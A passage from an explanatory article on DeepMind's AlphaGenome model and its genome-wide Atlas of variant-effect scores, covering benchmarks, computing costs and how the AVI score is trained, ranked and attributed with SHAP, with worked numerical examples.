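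A separate group of scores records the larger of the two signals instead of the difference between them. These scores show whether a variant lies in an active element, even if the model predicts that the variant changes nothing there.

### Quantile scores

Effect scores from different tracks are hard to compare because a change of 0.3 might be routine for one track and exceptional for another. Avsec and colleagues therefore also express each score as a rank among common variants. They scored 348,126 SNVs on chromosome 22 with an allele frequency above 1% in at least one gnomAD ancestry group, then recorded the distribution of scores for each track. A new variant's quantile score for a track is its position in the distribution for that track.

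For scores with a direction, they stretch the scale so that it runs from −1 to +1:

quantile score = 2 × (share of common variants with a lower score) − 1

A variant in the middle of the distribution gets 0, and one that scores higher than 99.5% of common variants gets 0.99. Common variants are a useful baseline because few of them have large harmful effects.

The SNV rs9610445 changes an A to a C in the gene *APOL4*. In GTEx data, the C is associated with lower expression of the gene in the colon. AlphaGenome gives the variant an effect score of −1.52 and a quantile score of −1.00, so hardly any common variant has a stronger predicted reduction. The predictions also suggest that the variant may lower expression by disrupting a splice site, which leads to a faulty RNA copy.

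A high quantile score means the predicted change is unusual, but not necessarily large or harmful. If common variants barely affect a track, even a small change can rank near the top. AlphaGenome 2 doesn't report quantile scores.

### The *TAL1* mutations

The leukaemia mutations around *TAL1* show how scores from several modalities can fit together. One of them replaces a C with ACG about 7,500 letters from the gene. Earlier experiments had shown that this creates a new enhancer, which makes *TAL1* overactive. AlphaGenome has no tracks for the cell type in which this leukaemia begins, so the team used the tracks for the closest available match, an early type of blood-forming cell.

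At the mutation site, the model predicted an increase in two histone marks typical of active enhancers. Near the start of *TAL1*, it predicted a decrease in two marks associated with silent DNA. It also predicted more *TAL1* RNA and an increase along the gene in a mark that accompanies active transcription. These predictions are consistent with each other and with the experiments.

To check whether any insertion at this site would have produced the same predictions, the team compared the patients' insertions with random insertions of the same length in the same places. For the one SNV in the group, the controls were the other possible changes at that position. The patients' mutations raised predicted *TAL1* expression more than the controls did. The difference was largest in tracks for the thymus and blood-forming cells, where this leukaemia would be expected to originate.

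To find out which letters were responsible, the team then used in silico mutagenesis, which changes each letter in turn and records how the predictions change. In the reference sequence, no change within 40 letters of the site affected predicted *TAL1* expression. With the insertion, changes to a newly formed binding site for the transcription factor MYB did affect it. Laboratory work had already identified this site. The analysis also pointed to a second site nearby that resembles those bound by the ETS family of transcription factors. Nobody has established this second site's role.

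In this example, researchers already knew that the mutations activate *TAL1* and where to look. Someone who finds an unfamiliar variant in a patient doesn't know which of the thousands of scores to trust. The benchmarks give a better idea of how often AlphaGenome is right.

### Results on the benchmarks

The team first tested how well the model predicts measurements in parts of the genome it had not trained on. It beat the best external model in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of the results use a measure called relative improvement, which compares AlphaGenome's lead with the other model's own lead over chance:

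relative improvement = 100% × (AlphaGenome − other model) ÷ (other model − chance)

By this measure, AlphaGenome was 6.3% better than Orca, a specialist model, at predicting chromatin contacts, and 42.3% better at predicting how contacts differ between cell types. It was 14.7% better than Borzoi at predicting how a gene's expression differs between cell types. This last task remains challenging, according to the *Nature* paper, and AlphaGenome predicts a gene's overall expression level much more reliably.

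AlphaGenome matched or beat the best external model at predicting the effects of variants in 25 of 26 comparisons, although the preprint counted 24. Google DeepMind's researchers chose the comparisons, but many of the datasets came from earlier work by other groups. For most tests, the DeepMind researchers developed the scoring formulas on one set of chromosomes and reported results from another.

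The table shows some of the results. auROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would give 0.5. AUPRC measures how well a score picks out the positive cases, and its best value is 1.

| Task | Measure | AlphaGenome | Best external model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a variant on gene expression | Rank correlation | 0.49 | 0.39 (Borzoi) |
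| Whether a variant raises or lowers expression | auROC | 0.80 | 0.75 (Borzoi) |
| Which variants cause a change in expression, after extra training | auROC | 0.75 | 0.71 (Borzoi) |
| Which variants change where an RNA copy ends | AUPRC | 0.63 | 0.62 (Borzoi) |
| Disease-causing variants that are silent or deep in introns | AUPRC | 0.66 | 0.64 (Pangolin) |
| Disease-causing variants close to splice sites | AUPRC | 0.57 | 0.55 (Pangolin) |
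| Disease-causing missense variants that AlphaMissense rates as likely harmless | AUPRC | 0.18 | 0.16 (Pangolin, DeltaSplice) |
| Variants that disrupt splicing in a laboratory test | AUPRC | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

AlphaGenome's lead in splicing is small. It lost only the comparison in the last row, which uses the same 27,733-variant experiment that Zeng and Li had used to test Pangolin. The 0.18 for missense variants compares with about 0.05 for guessing, because only about 5% of the variants in that set cause disease. Many of the disease-causing ones probably damage the protein itself in ways that AlphaMissense missed, which a splicing score does not measure.

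The improvement is larger for predicting changes in gene expression. The test used variants from GTEx that each had at least a 90% probability, based on statistical analysis, of being the true cause of a change in expression. At a confidence threshold where predictions get the direction of the change right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome covers 41% of these variants and Borzoi covers 19%.

This could help interpret genome-wide association studies, which often identify a region without showing whether the responsible variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. The team examined 18,537 groups of candidate variants from such studies. With a threshold that had given 80% accuracy on the GTEx variants, AlphaGenome predicted a direction for at least one variant in 49% of the groups. That variant may not be the responsible one, and the share fell to 11% when the team weighted each prediction by the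 probability that the variant was the cause.

AlphaGenome is much better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Across the GTEx variants, predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.50, but this fell to 0.10 when the team compared only the sizes of the effects. For variants that alter the binding of the transcription factor SPI1, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.12. The drop was smaller for accessibility, from 0.74 to 0.45. Users should therefore be cautious about comparing two variants' scores to judge which one changes a gene's expression more. However, these tests included only variants with a known effect, so they don't measure how well the scores separate such variants from those that do nothing.

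Identifying which variants change expression is harder than predicting the direction of the change. AlphaGenome's RNA-seq scores alone distinguished these variants from others at similar distances from the gene with an auROC of 0.68, about the same as Borzoi. The auROC rose to 0.75 when the team trained a second, simpler model to combine AlphaGenome's scores from several modalities. Other modalities evidently contain information about gene expression that the RNA-seq scores miss.

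AlphaGenome was 8% better on average than its main competitor for accessibility, the specialist model ChromBPNet, at predicting how variants change accessibility across five datasets. In a separate test on laboratory measurements of mutated regulatory elements, its accessibility scores for the matching cell type only equalled those of ChromBPNet and Borzoi, with a correlation of 0.57. Combining several modalities and all cell types raised the correlation to 0.65, the best result on that test.

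The team also tested whether AlphaGenome could identify the gene that an enhancer controls, using experiments that had switched off enhancers and recorded which genes responded. It did better than Borzoi, especially for enhancers more than 10,000 letters from the start of the gene, and came within 1% of a model that other researchers had trained specifically for this task. But both AlphaGenome and Borzoi underestimated the influence of very distant enhancers. Although AlphaGenome can take in a million letters of sequence, the *Nature* paper lists elements more than 100,000 letters away as an unsolved problem.

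These tests don't measure whether a variant causes disease by changing gene regulation. To study that, the team compared 338 non-coding variants linked to single-gene disorders and 1,140 linked to complex traits with about nine times as many matched controls. Variants with very high quantile scores were much more likely to belong to the linked groups than to the controls. But most of the linked variants, particularly those for complex traits, did not score that high.

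## Running the model on every position in the genome

To build the Atlas, Google DeepMind ran AlphaGenome on every possible SNV in hg38, the version of the human reference genome that most laboratories use. The team had already applied this method, in silico mutagenesis, to a few dozen letters near *TAL1*, and extended it to about 3 billion positions for the Atlas.

Switzerland Omics picks out one variant from the Atlas paper, a change from G to A at position 128,225,994 of chromosome 9. To score this variant, a program takes the stretch of the reference genome around the position and runs the model on it to predict all its tracks. The program then replaces the G with an A and runs the model again. It calculates the effect scores from the two sets of predictions and stores them. After doing the same for G to C and G to T, it moves on to position 128,225,995.

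Position numbers depend on the version of the reference genome. Some laboratories still have variants recorded against hg19, an older version, and Google DeepMind advises them to convert the positions with a program called LiftOver before using AlphaGenome.

Scoring all 9 billion SNVs has advantages besides covering new mutations, even though most of these variants will never come up in anyone's research. The AVI score ranks a variant against every other SNV in the genome, so every SNV needs a score. The collection of motifs also depends on complete coverage, because a binding site shows up as a run of neighbouring letters that all affect the predictions.

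### Insertions and deletions

There are too many possible indels to score them all. Ten inserted letters can form 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, and each could go in at any of 3 billion positions. That makes roughly 350,000 possible ten-letter insertions for every possible SNV. The team therefore scored only indels that researchers had already seen in people, more than 100 million of them, from gnomAD, UK Biobank and All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. An indel that appears for the first time in a patient is probably missing from the Atlas, so the patient's doctors would need someone to run the model on it.

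Indels are also harder to score, because the program has to line up predictions for two alleles of different lengths. It does this with a method that Google DeepMind adapted from SpliceAI.

Even after realignment, an insertion can slightly change AlphaGenome's predictions by pushing letters across the boundaries between the model's 128-letter segments, even if it has no biological effect. According to Agentpedia's *AlphaGenome Atlas: Complete Guide* (2026), the team scored indels with shift augmentation. This usually means running the model several times, with the DNA moved along by a few letters each time, and averaging the results so that the position of the boundaries matters less. SNVs don't have this problem because they don't shift any letters.

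The same indel can also be described in several ways. If the reference reads GCAAAAT, losing any one of the four As produces the same sequence, GCAAAT. Geneticists normally record the leftmost position, but not every file does this. AlphaGenome's software includes a function that converts an indel to its leftmost position, but users have to call it themselves.

### What the Atlas stores for each variant

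Each variant has about 27,000 scores on average. The number depends on how many genes are in range, because each gene has its own expression scores. With ten genes in range, the 667 human RNA-seq tracks alone produce 6,670 scores.

About 15,000 of the 27,000 scores describe a difference between the two alleles. The other 12,000 are what Google DeepMind calls active-allele scores, which record the larger of the two predicted signals. They are useful because the same relative change can happen in very different places, as in this made-up example:

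| Variant | Signal with reference allele | Signal with alternative allele | Effect score | Active-allele score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a busy enhancer | 299 | 149 | −1 | 299 |
| In nearly silent DNA | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The effect scores are identical, but the first variant removes half of a strong signal and the second removes half of a very weak one, so a researcher would normally follow up the first. Active-allele scores exist for gene expression, accessibility, histone marks and transcription factor binding, but not for splicing or chromatin contacts, which is one reason there are fewer of them than effect scores. Active-allele scores don't measure a change, so counting all 27,000 numbers as predicted effects overstates how much information the Atlas has about a variant's effects.

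The scores also leave out most of the detail in the model's predictions. A splicing score alone, for example, doesn't show which splice site is affected. To see that, a researcher needs the model's full output for the variant.

Even 27,000 numbers are too many to read. *Alphagenome Tools*, a software interface from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard Medical School, returns only the AVI score by default. If the user requests a type of measurement such as RNA-seq, it returns the 20 tracks with the largest predicted effects. The largest of several thousand predictions are more likely than average to be overestimates.

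### Data volume

The total of about 240 trillion scores is consistent with the size that Google DeepMind gives for the Atlas:

1 petabyte ÷ 240 trillion scores ≈ 4 bytes per score

Four bytes is a standard size for storing a decimal number on a computer. The indels add only about 1% to the total.

The scores for each variant take up around 110 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte laptop drive could hold them for about 9 million variants. The file with the AVI scores of all SNVs is 88.5 gigabytes, less than a ten-thousandth the size of the full set of scores, and would fit on the same drive.

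### Computing time

A single H100 graphics processor needs less than a second per variant, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. Taking one second as the upper limit gives:

9 billion seconds ÷ 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 285 years

The work is easy to divide because each position's result doesn't depend on the others. A thousand such processors could finish in about three and a half months, and ten thousand in ten or eleven days.

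Distillation reduced the computation to this size. Running all 64 teacher models on every SNV would have taken about 18,000 processor-years. Even averaging four separately trained models, which is about as accurate as using the distilled model, would have taken more than 1,100 processor-years.

Independent measurements suggest that the 285-year estimate is reasonable. In *Benchmarking AlphaGenome on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford timed the model on seven types of graphics processor. A single run on a full million letters took about 0.2 seconds on an H200, which is newer than the H100, and 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on an older A40, GenomicsxAI reports. The RTX 6000 did not have enough memory for sequences that long.

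The three SNVs at a position can share one prediction for the reference allele, so each position needs four runs, or 12 billion for the genome. These runs would take about 76 years on one H200 and more than 500 years on one A40. Neither figure includes the time to calculate and save the scores.

Using less DNA per run would reduce the computing time. On the H200, a run with 131,000 letters took 27 milliseconds, less than a seventh of the time for a full-length run. But many distant enhancers and genes would fall outside the shorter stretch, so the model could not predict a variant's effect on them.

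How useful stored scores are to an ordinary laboratory depends on how many variants it wants to examine. The table is based on one H100 taking one second per variant.

| Task | Variants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One person's rare variants | 65,000–80,000 | 18–22 hours |
| All of one person's variants | 4.3–5.3 million | 50–61 days |
| The indels in the Atlas | Over 100 million | At least 3 years |
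| Every possible SNV | About 9 billion | 285 years |

The Atlas helps studies of large populations more than it helps a laboratory with one patient, which could have scored that patient's rare variants overnight on a suitable processor. UK Biobank contains hundreds of millions of non-coding variants, and scoring each hundred million would take one processor about three years. Google DeepMind also offers a free online service that runs AlphaGenome on request, but according to Agentpedia it is meant for thousands of predictions, not for jobs with a million variants.

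### What precomputation fixes in advance

Storing the scores means that two laboratories looking up the same variant get the same numbers, but users have to accept several choices that Google DeepMind made before it computed the scores.

Each score describes a variant in an otherwise unchanged reference genome, which nobody has. A typical person differs from the reference at about 1,500 to 1,800 places per million letters, and the stored predictions don't account for these differences in the surrounding DNA.

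The model also takes in one sequence at a time, while people have two copies of most chromosomes. If someone inherits a variant with an effect score of −1 from only one parent, and the variant affects only its own copy, their total signal falls by about a quarter because the other copy is normal.

The Atlas also changes only one letter at a time (apart from the indels), and the combined effect of two variants isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two SNVs lie in the same binding site, each is enough to stop a transcription factor from binding, and each has an effect score of −1. The second variant may not lower the signal any further, because the protein already can't bind. Adding the scores would give −2, which means a fall to a quarter of the original signal.

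Storing predictions for every combination of variants is not feasible. There are about 2.7 trillion possible pairs of SNVs within 100 letters of each other, 300 times the number of single SNVs. At one second per pair, running the model on them all would take about 86,000 processor-years. A researcher who knows that a patient has two particular variants can put both into one sequence and run the model on it. This also works for larger changes, although Google DeepMind warns that it has not tested the model's accuracy on large rearrangements of DNA or on artificial sequences.

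Expression and splicing scores also depend on a catalogue of genes, which the scoring program uses to locate each gene and its exons. If the catalogue lacks an exon, the expression score leaves out the RNA that the model predicts there. Gene catalogues improve over time, so the stored scores can go out of date, as Illumina's SpliceAI table did.

Finally, the Atlas uses the first version of AlphaGenome. Google DeepMind calls the Atlas "a baseline rather than an endpoint" and expects its maps of the genome to improve along with its models. Two months later, Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) announced a better model in *AlphaGenome 2*. In one test, the new model had to find variants that change gene expression in particular types of cell. They report that, at a threshold where 90% of its selections were correct, it found twice as many as earlier models did.

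Scoring every SNV again with AlphaGenome 2 could take much more computation, because the newer model handles one tissue or cell type at a time. Covering 100 cell types might take up to 100 times as many runs as covering one. The 7 million variants that Gayoso and colleagues scored are fewer than one in a thousand of all possible SNVs.

Google DeepMind now recommends AlphaGenome 2 for most new analyses and the first version for reproducing earlier results. The newer model also predicts DNA methylation, a chemical modification that can affect gene activity. The Atlas scores do not cover methylation.

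## How the AVI score is calculated

A researcher cannot rank one patient's 70,000 rare variants by 27,000 scores each. To produce a single ranking, the Atlas team trained a small model to distinguish human variants that are rare in every population from those that are more common in at least one. Natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so a variant that resembles the rare group is more likely to be harmful. The model measures how closely each variant resembles that group, and the AVI score is the variant's rank on this measure among all possible SNVs.

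### The 18 inputs

The model's only information about a variant is a list of 18 numbers, which Switzerland Omics sets out in its summary of the Atlas paper:

| Source | Inputs | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | 10 | Predicted changes in DNase-seq, ATAC-seq, transcription factor binding, histone marks, CAGE, PRO-cap, RNA-seq, polyadenylation, splicing and chromatin contacts |
| AlphaMissense | 1 | How likely an amino acid change is to be harmful |
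| Variant Effect Predictor | 3 | Whether the variant creates a stop signal or shifts the reading frame; whether it removes the start signal; whether it removes the stop signal |
| Conservation scores | 2 | How well evolution has preserved the position, according to alignments of 470 and 241 mammals |
| Indel flags | 2 | Whether the variant is an insertion; whether it is a deletion |

The ten AlphaGenome inputs cover the same modalities as the model's tracks, except that accessibility and transcription start have two inputs each, one per laboratory method. Polyadenylation, the step that ends an RNA copy and adds a tail of As, also has its own input. Each input summarises a whole modality, so the AVI score cannot show whether a predicted change occurs in macrophages or in neurons. Researchers need the effect scores to find that out.

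The Variant Effect Predictor, a program from the European genome database Ensembl, determines how a variant affects a gene's codons. AVI uses three yes-or-no results from it. For example, changing the codon CAG to TAG creates a stop signal, and deleting one letter from a coding sequence shifts every codon after it. AlphaMissense has no scores for these changes because they do not swap one amino acid for another.

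The 71 million missense variants that AlphaMissense covers make up less than 1% of all SNVs. For an SNV in non-coding DNA, the protein inputs and the indel flags contain no information, so the score depends on the ten AlphaGenome inputs and the two conservation scores. Any difference in AVI score between the three SNVs at such a position must come from AlphaGenome's predictions, because all three have the same conservation scores.

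AVI does not use allele frequency as an input, although many other programs do. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of such programs, calls it strong evidence about whether a variant causes disease. AVI cannot use it because the training labels are based on frequency, so the model would just learn to predict the labels from frequency. Leaving it out also means that the model scores a mutation nobody has ever seen on the same basis as a well-known one.

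### Using rarity as a stand-in for harm

The training variants come from version 4.1 of gnomAD. The team labelled a variant "proxy impactful" if its filtering allele frequency was below 0.1%, and "proxy neutral" if the frequency was between 0.1% and 99.9%. Variants above 99.9% got neither label. At those positions, nearly everyone in at least one ancestry group has the alternative allele, so the reference genome has the unusual letter.

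The filtering allele frequency is a cautious estimate of an allele's frequency. The number of carriers in a sample depends partly on luck, so gnomAD calculates a lower bound that the true frequency exceeds with 95% confidence. For example, an allele found on 25 of 20,000 chromosomes from one ancestry group has an observed frequency of 0.125%, but its filtering frequency is only about 0.087%, so it counts as "proxy impactful". If it had appeared on 30 chromosomes, its filtering frequency would be about 0.108% and it would count as "proxy neutral".

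gnomAD does this calculation for each ancestry group, and the label depends on the highest result. An allele found in 2% of chromosomes in East Asia and nowhere else may look rare in the worldwide total, but selection has evidently tolerated it where it occurs.

A simple formula from population genetics shows why harmful alleles seldom become common. Suppose that carriers of an allele have fewer children than other people by a proportion s, and that mutation creates new copies at a rate u per generation. In a large population, the allele settles near the frequency at which the losses equal the gains:

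frequency ≈ u ÷ s

A newborn has about 57 new SNVs among 6.2 billion inherited letters, each of which could have changed in three ways, so u is about 3 in a billion. If carriers of an allele have 1% fewer children, its expected frequency is about 0.00003%, less than 1/3,000 of the 0.1% cutoff. Chance can make such an allele more common, especially in a population with few founders, but a variant that has reached the cutoff is usually not very harmful.

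A variant can be rare and still be harmless. Every mutation starts as a single copy, and a harmless one can become common only by chance, over many generations. Most disappear before that. Most variants in the "proxy impactful" group must therefore be harmless, like nearly all of a typical person's rare variants.

The model can still learn from these labels because harmless variants have much the same features in both groups. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 5% of the rare variants are harmful and none of the common ones are, and that 10% of harmful variants destroy a splice site but only 0.1% of harmless ones do. The share of variants that destroy a splice site would then be:

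rare group: 5% × 10% + 95% × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

common group: 0.1%

Destroyed splice sites would be about six times as frequent in the rare group, so the model would learn to give them a large weight, even though 95% of the "impactful" labels were wrong.

The frequency rule also labels some variants neutral even though they affect health. One is the variant that causes sickle cell anaemia, which is common in parts of Africa because a single copy protects against malaria. The rule gives the same label to most hits from genome-wide association studies, which mainly detect common variants. A low AVI score is therefore weak evidence that a variant has no influence on a condition like heart disease in old age, which hardly affects how many children people have.

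Switzerland Omics calls the 0.1% cutoff pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary, since allele frequency is continuous. For example, a variant with a filtering frequency of 0.11% gets the same label as one at 40% and the opposite label from one at 0.09%. Switzerland Omics adds that such cutoffs are common in studies of rare variants.

CADD and AlphaMissense also rely on selection for their training labels, but CADD's "harmful" group consists of simulated mutations, and AlphaMissense's consists of variants that nobody has observed. Both of AVI's groups consist of variants found in people. A mutation that no embryo survives is therefore never in AVI's training data, and AVI can identify it only by its resemblance to milder ones.

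AVI's training also differs from the score's main clinical use. The training compares rare variants with common ones, but a doctor who has discarded the common variants needs to compare rare variants with each other. REVEL, an older program for missense variants, addresses this by using rare harmless variants in training instead of common ones. For AVI to work in this setting, the features that distinguish rare variants from common ones must also distinguish harmful rare variants from harmless rare ones. This is plausible, but only tests on rare variants can confirm it. ClinVar is available for such tests because the team did not use its classifications as training labels.

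### Correcting for mutation rates

How common a variant is depends on how often the mutation occurs, as well as on selection. When a C is followed by a G, cells often attach a small chemical group to the C. That C is then about ten times as likely to mutate into a T as an average letter is to change. Because the same mutation arises independently in many families, the variant is more likely to pass the 0.1% cutoff, whether or not it is harmful.

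Without a correction, the model could treat signs of slow mutation as signs of harm. The DNA letters themselves are not among its inputs, but some of the inputs are related to them. For example, conservation scores tend to be lower where letters mutate quickly.

The team therefore balanced the rare and common groups within 96 types of SNV. A type consists of the change itself and the letters on either side. There are 64 possible three-letter sequences, and the middle letter of each can change in three ways, which makes 192 types. But DNA has two chains, so a change from TCA to TTA on one chain is a change from TGA to TAA on the other. Counting each such pair once gives:

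64 × 3 ÷ 2 = 96

Suppose rare variants outnumber common ones by 20 to 1 among ACG-to-ATG changes and by 60 to 1 among changes of another type. Balancing makes the ratio the same for both types, so the type of change no longer helps predict the label.

For indels of up to ten letters, the team balanced the groups by length, because shorter indels arise more often. Mutation rates also vary with factors other than the neighbouring letters, such as the region of the chromosome, and matching on three letters does not remove those differences.

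### A weighted sum with adjustable weights

The simplest way to combine the inputs would be to multiply each by a fixed weight and add up the results. But the importance of one piece of evidence can depend on another. A predicted change in splicing, for example, may be more worrying at a position that evolution has preserved for 100 million years. A conventional neural network can learn such interactions, but it is hard to see how it reaches a particular result. AVI is a compromise between the two:

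raw score = variant-specific term + global term + indel offset

Let x₁ to x₁₆ be the 16 biological inputs, and v the two indel flags. The full formula is then:

raw score = [Σ wᵢ(x, v) · xᵢ + b(x, v)] + [Σ gᵢ · xᵢ + c] + o(v)

The raw score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the variant belongs to the rare group. A score of 0 means the model assigns both groups equal probability, and a higher score means the variant more closely resembles the rare group.

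The global term is a weighted sum whose weights gᵢ and constant c are the same for every variant, much as in CADD's logistic regression.

The variant-specific term has the same form, but its weights wᵢ and constant b differ between variants. A small neural network takes in all 18 numbers for a variant and produces its 16 weights and constant. The model then multiplies these weights by the same 16 inputs. The network may put most of the weight on splicing for one variant, and on conservation or the AlphaMissense score for another. A network that generates weights for another model is called a hypernetwork.

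The last step in producing these weights passes each one through a function whose result is always positive. Some versions of the model use the exponential function and others use softplus:

exponential: eᶻ  softplus: ln(1 + eᶻ)

For z = −2, both give about 0.13. For z = 2, the exponential gives 7.4 and softplus gives 2.1, so the exponential version can react more strongly to a particular combination. The network can reduce an input's weight almost to zero, but because weights cannot be negative, it cannot turn evidence of damage into evidence of safety within this term.

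The indel offset raises or lowers the starting point for insertions and deletions. It makes no difference for SNVs.

Since the variant-specific and global terms use the same inputs, their weights can be added together:

raw score = Σ (wᵢ + gᵢ) · xᵢ + b + c + o

Each variant thus has one total weight per input, and a researcher could see how much the splicing prediction added to the score. This is easier to interpret than the output of a conventional network. But the weights depend on the inputs. If the splicing prediction were different, the weight on conservation might change too, so multiplying an input by its weight does not capture its full effect on the score. The feature attributions account for this.

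### Training and averaging

The network that generates the weights has two layers of 16 or 32 units each. This implies that the whole model has one or two thousand parameters, compared with AlphaGenome's 450 million. A small model is less able to memorise individual variants, which matters because so many labels are wrong. The team limited memorisation further by switching off a random 40% of the units at each training step and by penalising large values inside the network.

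During training, a formula called the sigmoid converts the raw score into a probability that the variant is in the rare group:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−raw score))

A raw score of 2 becomes a probability of 88%. The training program then calculates a penalty from the probability that the model gave to the correct label:

penalty = −ln(probability of the correct label)

If the variant is rare, the penalty is −ln(0.88), or about 0.13. If it is common, the model gave the correct label a probability of only 12%, so the penalty is −ln(0.12), or about 2.1. The program adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty across all the training variants.

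After training, AVI keeps the raw score and discards the probability, which would be easy to misread. The probability concerns whether a variant is rare, not whether it is harmful, and applies to a data set in which the team artificially balanced the groups.

The published score averages the raw scores of six models, which the team chose from a larger set it had trained with different settings and different samples of the data. The six differ in network size, in whether they use the exponential or softplus, and in how they limit the constant b. As with AlphaGenome's 64 teachers, averaging cancels some of the individual models' errors. Because each model's raw score is a weighted sum of the same inputs, the average is too.

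### From the raw score to a rank

The team converts the raw score into a rank with the same PHRED formula as CADD. Turning the formula around gives the share of SNVs that score at least as high as a given variant:

share = 10^(−AVI ÷ 10)

*Incorporating LLM Embeddings for Variation Across the Human Genome* gives the number of possible SNVs in FAVOR, another database of variants, as 8,812,917,339. That is three for each of 2.94 billion positions. It is slightly below the usual figure of 9 billion because the reference genome still has gaps where the letters are unknown. The AVI scores correspond to these numbers of SNVs:

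| AVI score | Share scoring at least as high | Number of SNVs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 881 million |
| 20 | 1% | 88 million |
| 30 | 0.1% | 8.8 million |
| 40 | 0.01% | 0.9 million |

The highest-ranked SNV in the genome would have a score of about 99. The scale is logarithmic, so each one-point step covers fewer SNVs as scores rise. About 18 million SNVs score between 20 and 21, and 1.8 million score between 30 and 31. Because the score is based on rank, it doesn't measure the distance between raw scores. Two variants with nearly identical raw scores can be several points apart if many others lie between them.

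By definition, exactly 1% of SNVs have an AVI score of 20 or more, and this would be true even if only one SNV in a million affected health. A score of 20 therefore does not mean a 99% probability of disease. Whether a high-ranking variant makes someone ill also depends on which gene it affects, whether the person has one or two copies of the variant, and whether that gene is related to the person's symptoms.

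A variant can score in the top 1% of all possible SNVs and still be unlikely to cause a patient's disease. If a patient's 65,000 to 80,000 rare variants had the same distribution of scores as all possible SNVs, roughly 650 to 800 of them would score 20 or more. If one of these caused the disease, a randomly chosen one would have a less than 0.2% chance of being the cause. About 65 to 80 variants would score 30 or more.

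Agentpedia suggests that clinical teams can use the scale to predict roughly how many variants per genome will pass a threshold. This is only a first estimate, because the scale ranks each variant against all possible SNVs rather than those found in people. Selection has removed many of the most harmful variants from the population, so the real number is probably lower.

Coding and non-coding variants are also ranked together. AlphaMissense classifies about 23 million missense variants as likely harmful. If all of them scored above 20, they would fill about a quarter of the top 1%, although missense variants make up less than 1% of all SNVs. A variant in an enhancer could therefore have a modest AVI score and still be among the most disruptive in non-coding DNA. A study limited to non-coding DNA may do better to rank non-coding variants separately.

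The Atlas provides both a raw score and a PHRED-scaled rank, so a quoted AVI score is ambiguous unless the scale is given. Dutta and colleagues report a score of 0.570 for rs6983267, a variant on chromosome 8 associated with cancer risk, and interpret it as high predicted impact, but they do not say which scale it is on. If 0.570 is the raw score, the model places the variant slightly closer to the rare group than to the common one. If it is the PHRED score, about 88% of all SNVs score at least as high, so the predicted impact is low.

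### Feature attributions

The Atlas also uses a method called SHAP to divide each AVI score among the inputs that produced it. SHAP is based on work by the economist Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players whose contributions depend on each other. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the score as the payoff.

To measure an input's contribution, SHAP compares the model's output with and without it. "Without" means that SHAP replaces the input with typical values from other variants. The difference can depend on which other inputs are already present, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the inputs could be added. The contributions then add up exactly:

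raw score = baseline + sum of the contributions

The baseline is the score of a typical variant. The 18 inputs can be present or absent in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations, and SHAP programs often save time by calculating only a sample of them.

Positive contributions raise the score and negative ones lower it. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* applies SHAP to a different program, which classifies variants in hereditary cancer and does use allele frequency as an input. In that program, high allele frequencies had negative contributions, which moved variants towards the harmless category.

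That study also averaged the size of the contributions over 1,000 test variants to find which inputs mattered most. A general harmfulness score had the largest average, 0.214, and allele frequency had the fourth largest, 0.055. The Atlas provides contributions for each SNV instead of averages for the whole program. The file of contributions is 283.9 gigabytes, more than three times the size of the AVI score file.

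Google DeepMind groups the contributions into categories such as chromatin accessibility, splicing and conservation. Grouping helps because the contribution of a single effect is split among related inputs. For example, DNase-seq and ATAC-seq both measure accessibility, so a variant that makes a stretch of DNA less accessible may have two medium-sized contributions instead of one large one.

The contributions show how the model arrived at a score, not what happens in a cell. If AlphaGenome wrongly predicts that a variant creates a splice site, the attribution will still correctly show that the predicted splicing change raised the score. Some contributions also don't indicate a mechanism. When conservation accounts for most of a score, the position probably matters, but the contributions don't show why.

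### An invented variant, from inputs to attribution

The variant and all the numbers in this example, including the weights, are invented. An SNV lies in the middle of an intron. AlphaGenome predicts that it creates a false splice site, so its splicing input is 0.8. The position is moderately conserved, so one conservation input is 0.5. For simplicity, all other inputs are 0.

For this combination, the network generates a weight of 2.5 for splicing, a weight of 1.0 for conservation and a constant of 0.4. The global weights are 1.0 and 0.6, with a constant of −1.0. The calculation is:

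variant-specific term: 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.9

global term: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.1

indel offset: 0

raw score: 2.9 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.0

The other five models give 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3, so the average of the six is also 3.0. Suppose that 30 million of the 8.81 billion possible SNVs score at least this high:

AVI score = −10 × log₁₀(30 million ÷ 8.81 billion) ≈ 24.7

The variant is in the top 0.34% of the genome. For the attribution, SHAP needs the model's output for each combination of the two inputs that are not 0. Here the baseline is the output when both are absent:

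| Inputs present | Raw score |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.8 |
| Splicing only | 1.6 |
| Conservation only | −0.2 |
| Both | 3.0 |

Adding splicing first raises the score from −0.8 to 1.6, a difference of 2.4. Adding it after conservation raises the score from −0.2 to 3.0, a difference of 3.2. The average is 2.8, which is splicing's contribution. For conservation, the two differences are 0.6 and 1.4, with an average of 1.0. The result adds up as it should:

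−0.8 + 2.8 + 1.0 = 3.0

Splicing accounts for 2.8 of the 3.8 points above the baseline (74%), and conservation accounts for the other 1.0 (26%). Multiplying each input by its total weight would give the same 2.8 for splicing but only 0.8 for conservation. The 0.2 difference comes from the constant b, which is higher when both inputs are present.

The researcher would next look up the variant's splicing scores in the Atlas, find a tissue where AlphaGenome predicts a large change, and check RNA from that tissue for the false splice site. A missense variant could have the same AVI score of 24.7 with AlphaMissense as the main contributor. The RNA might then look normal, and the researcher would need to test the protein instead.

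## How well the AVI score separates harmful from harmless variants

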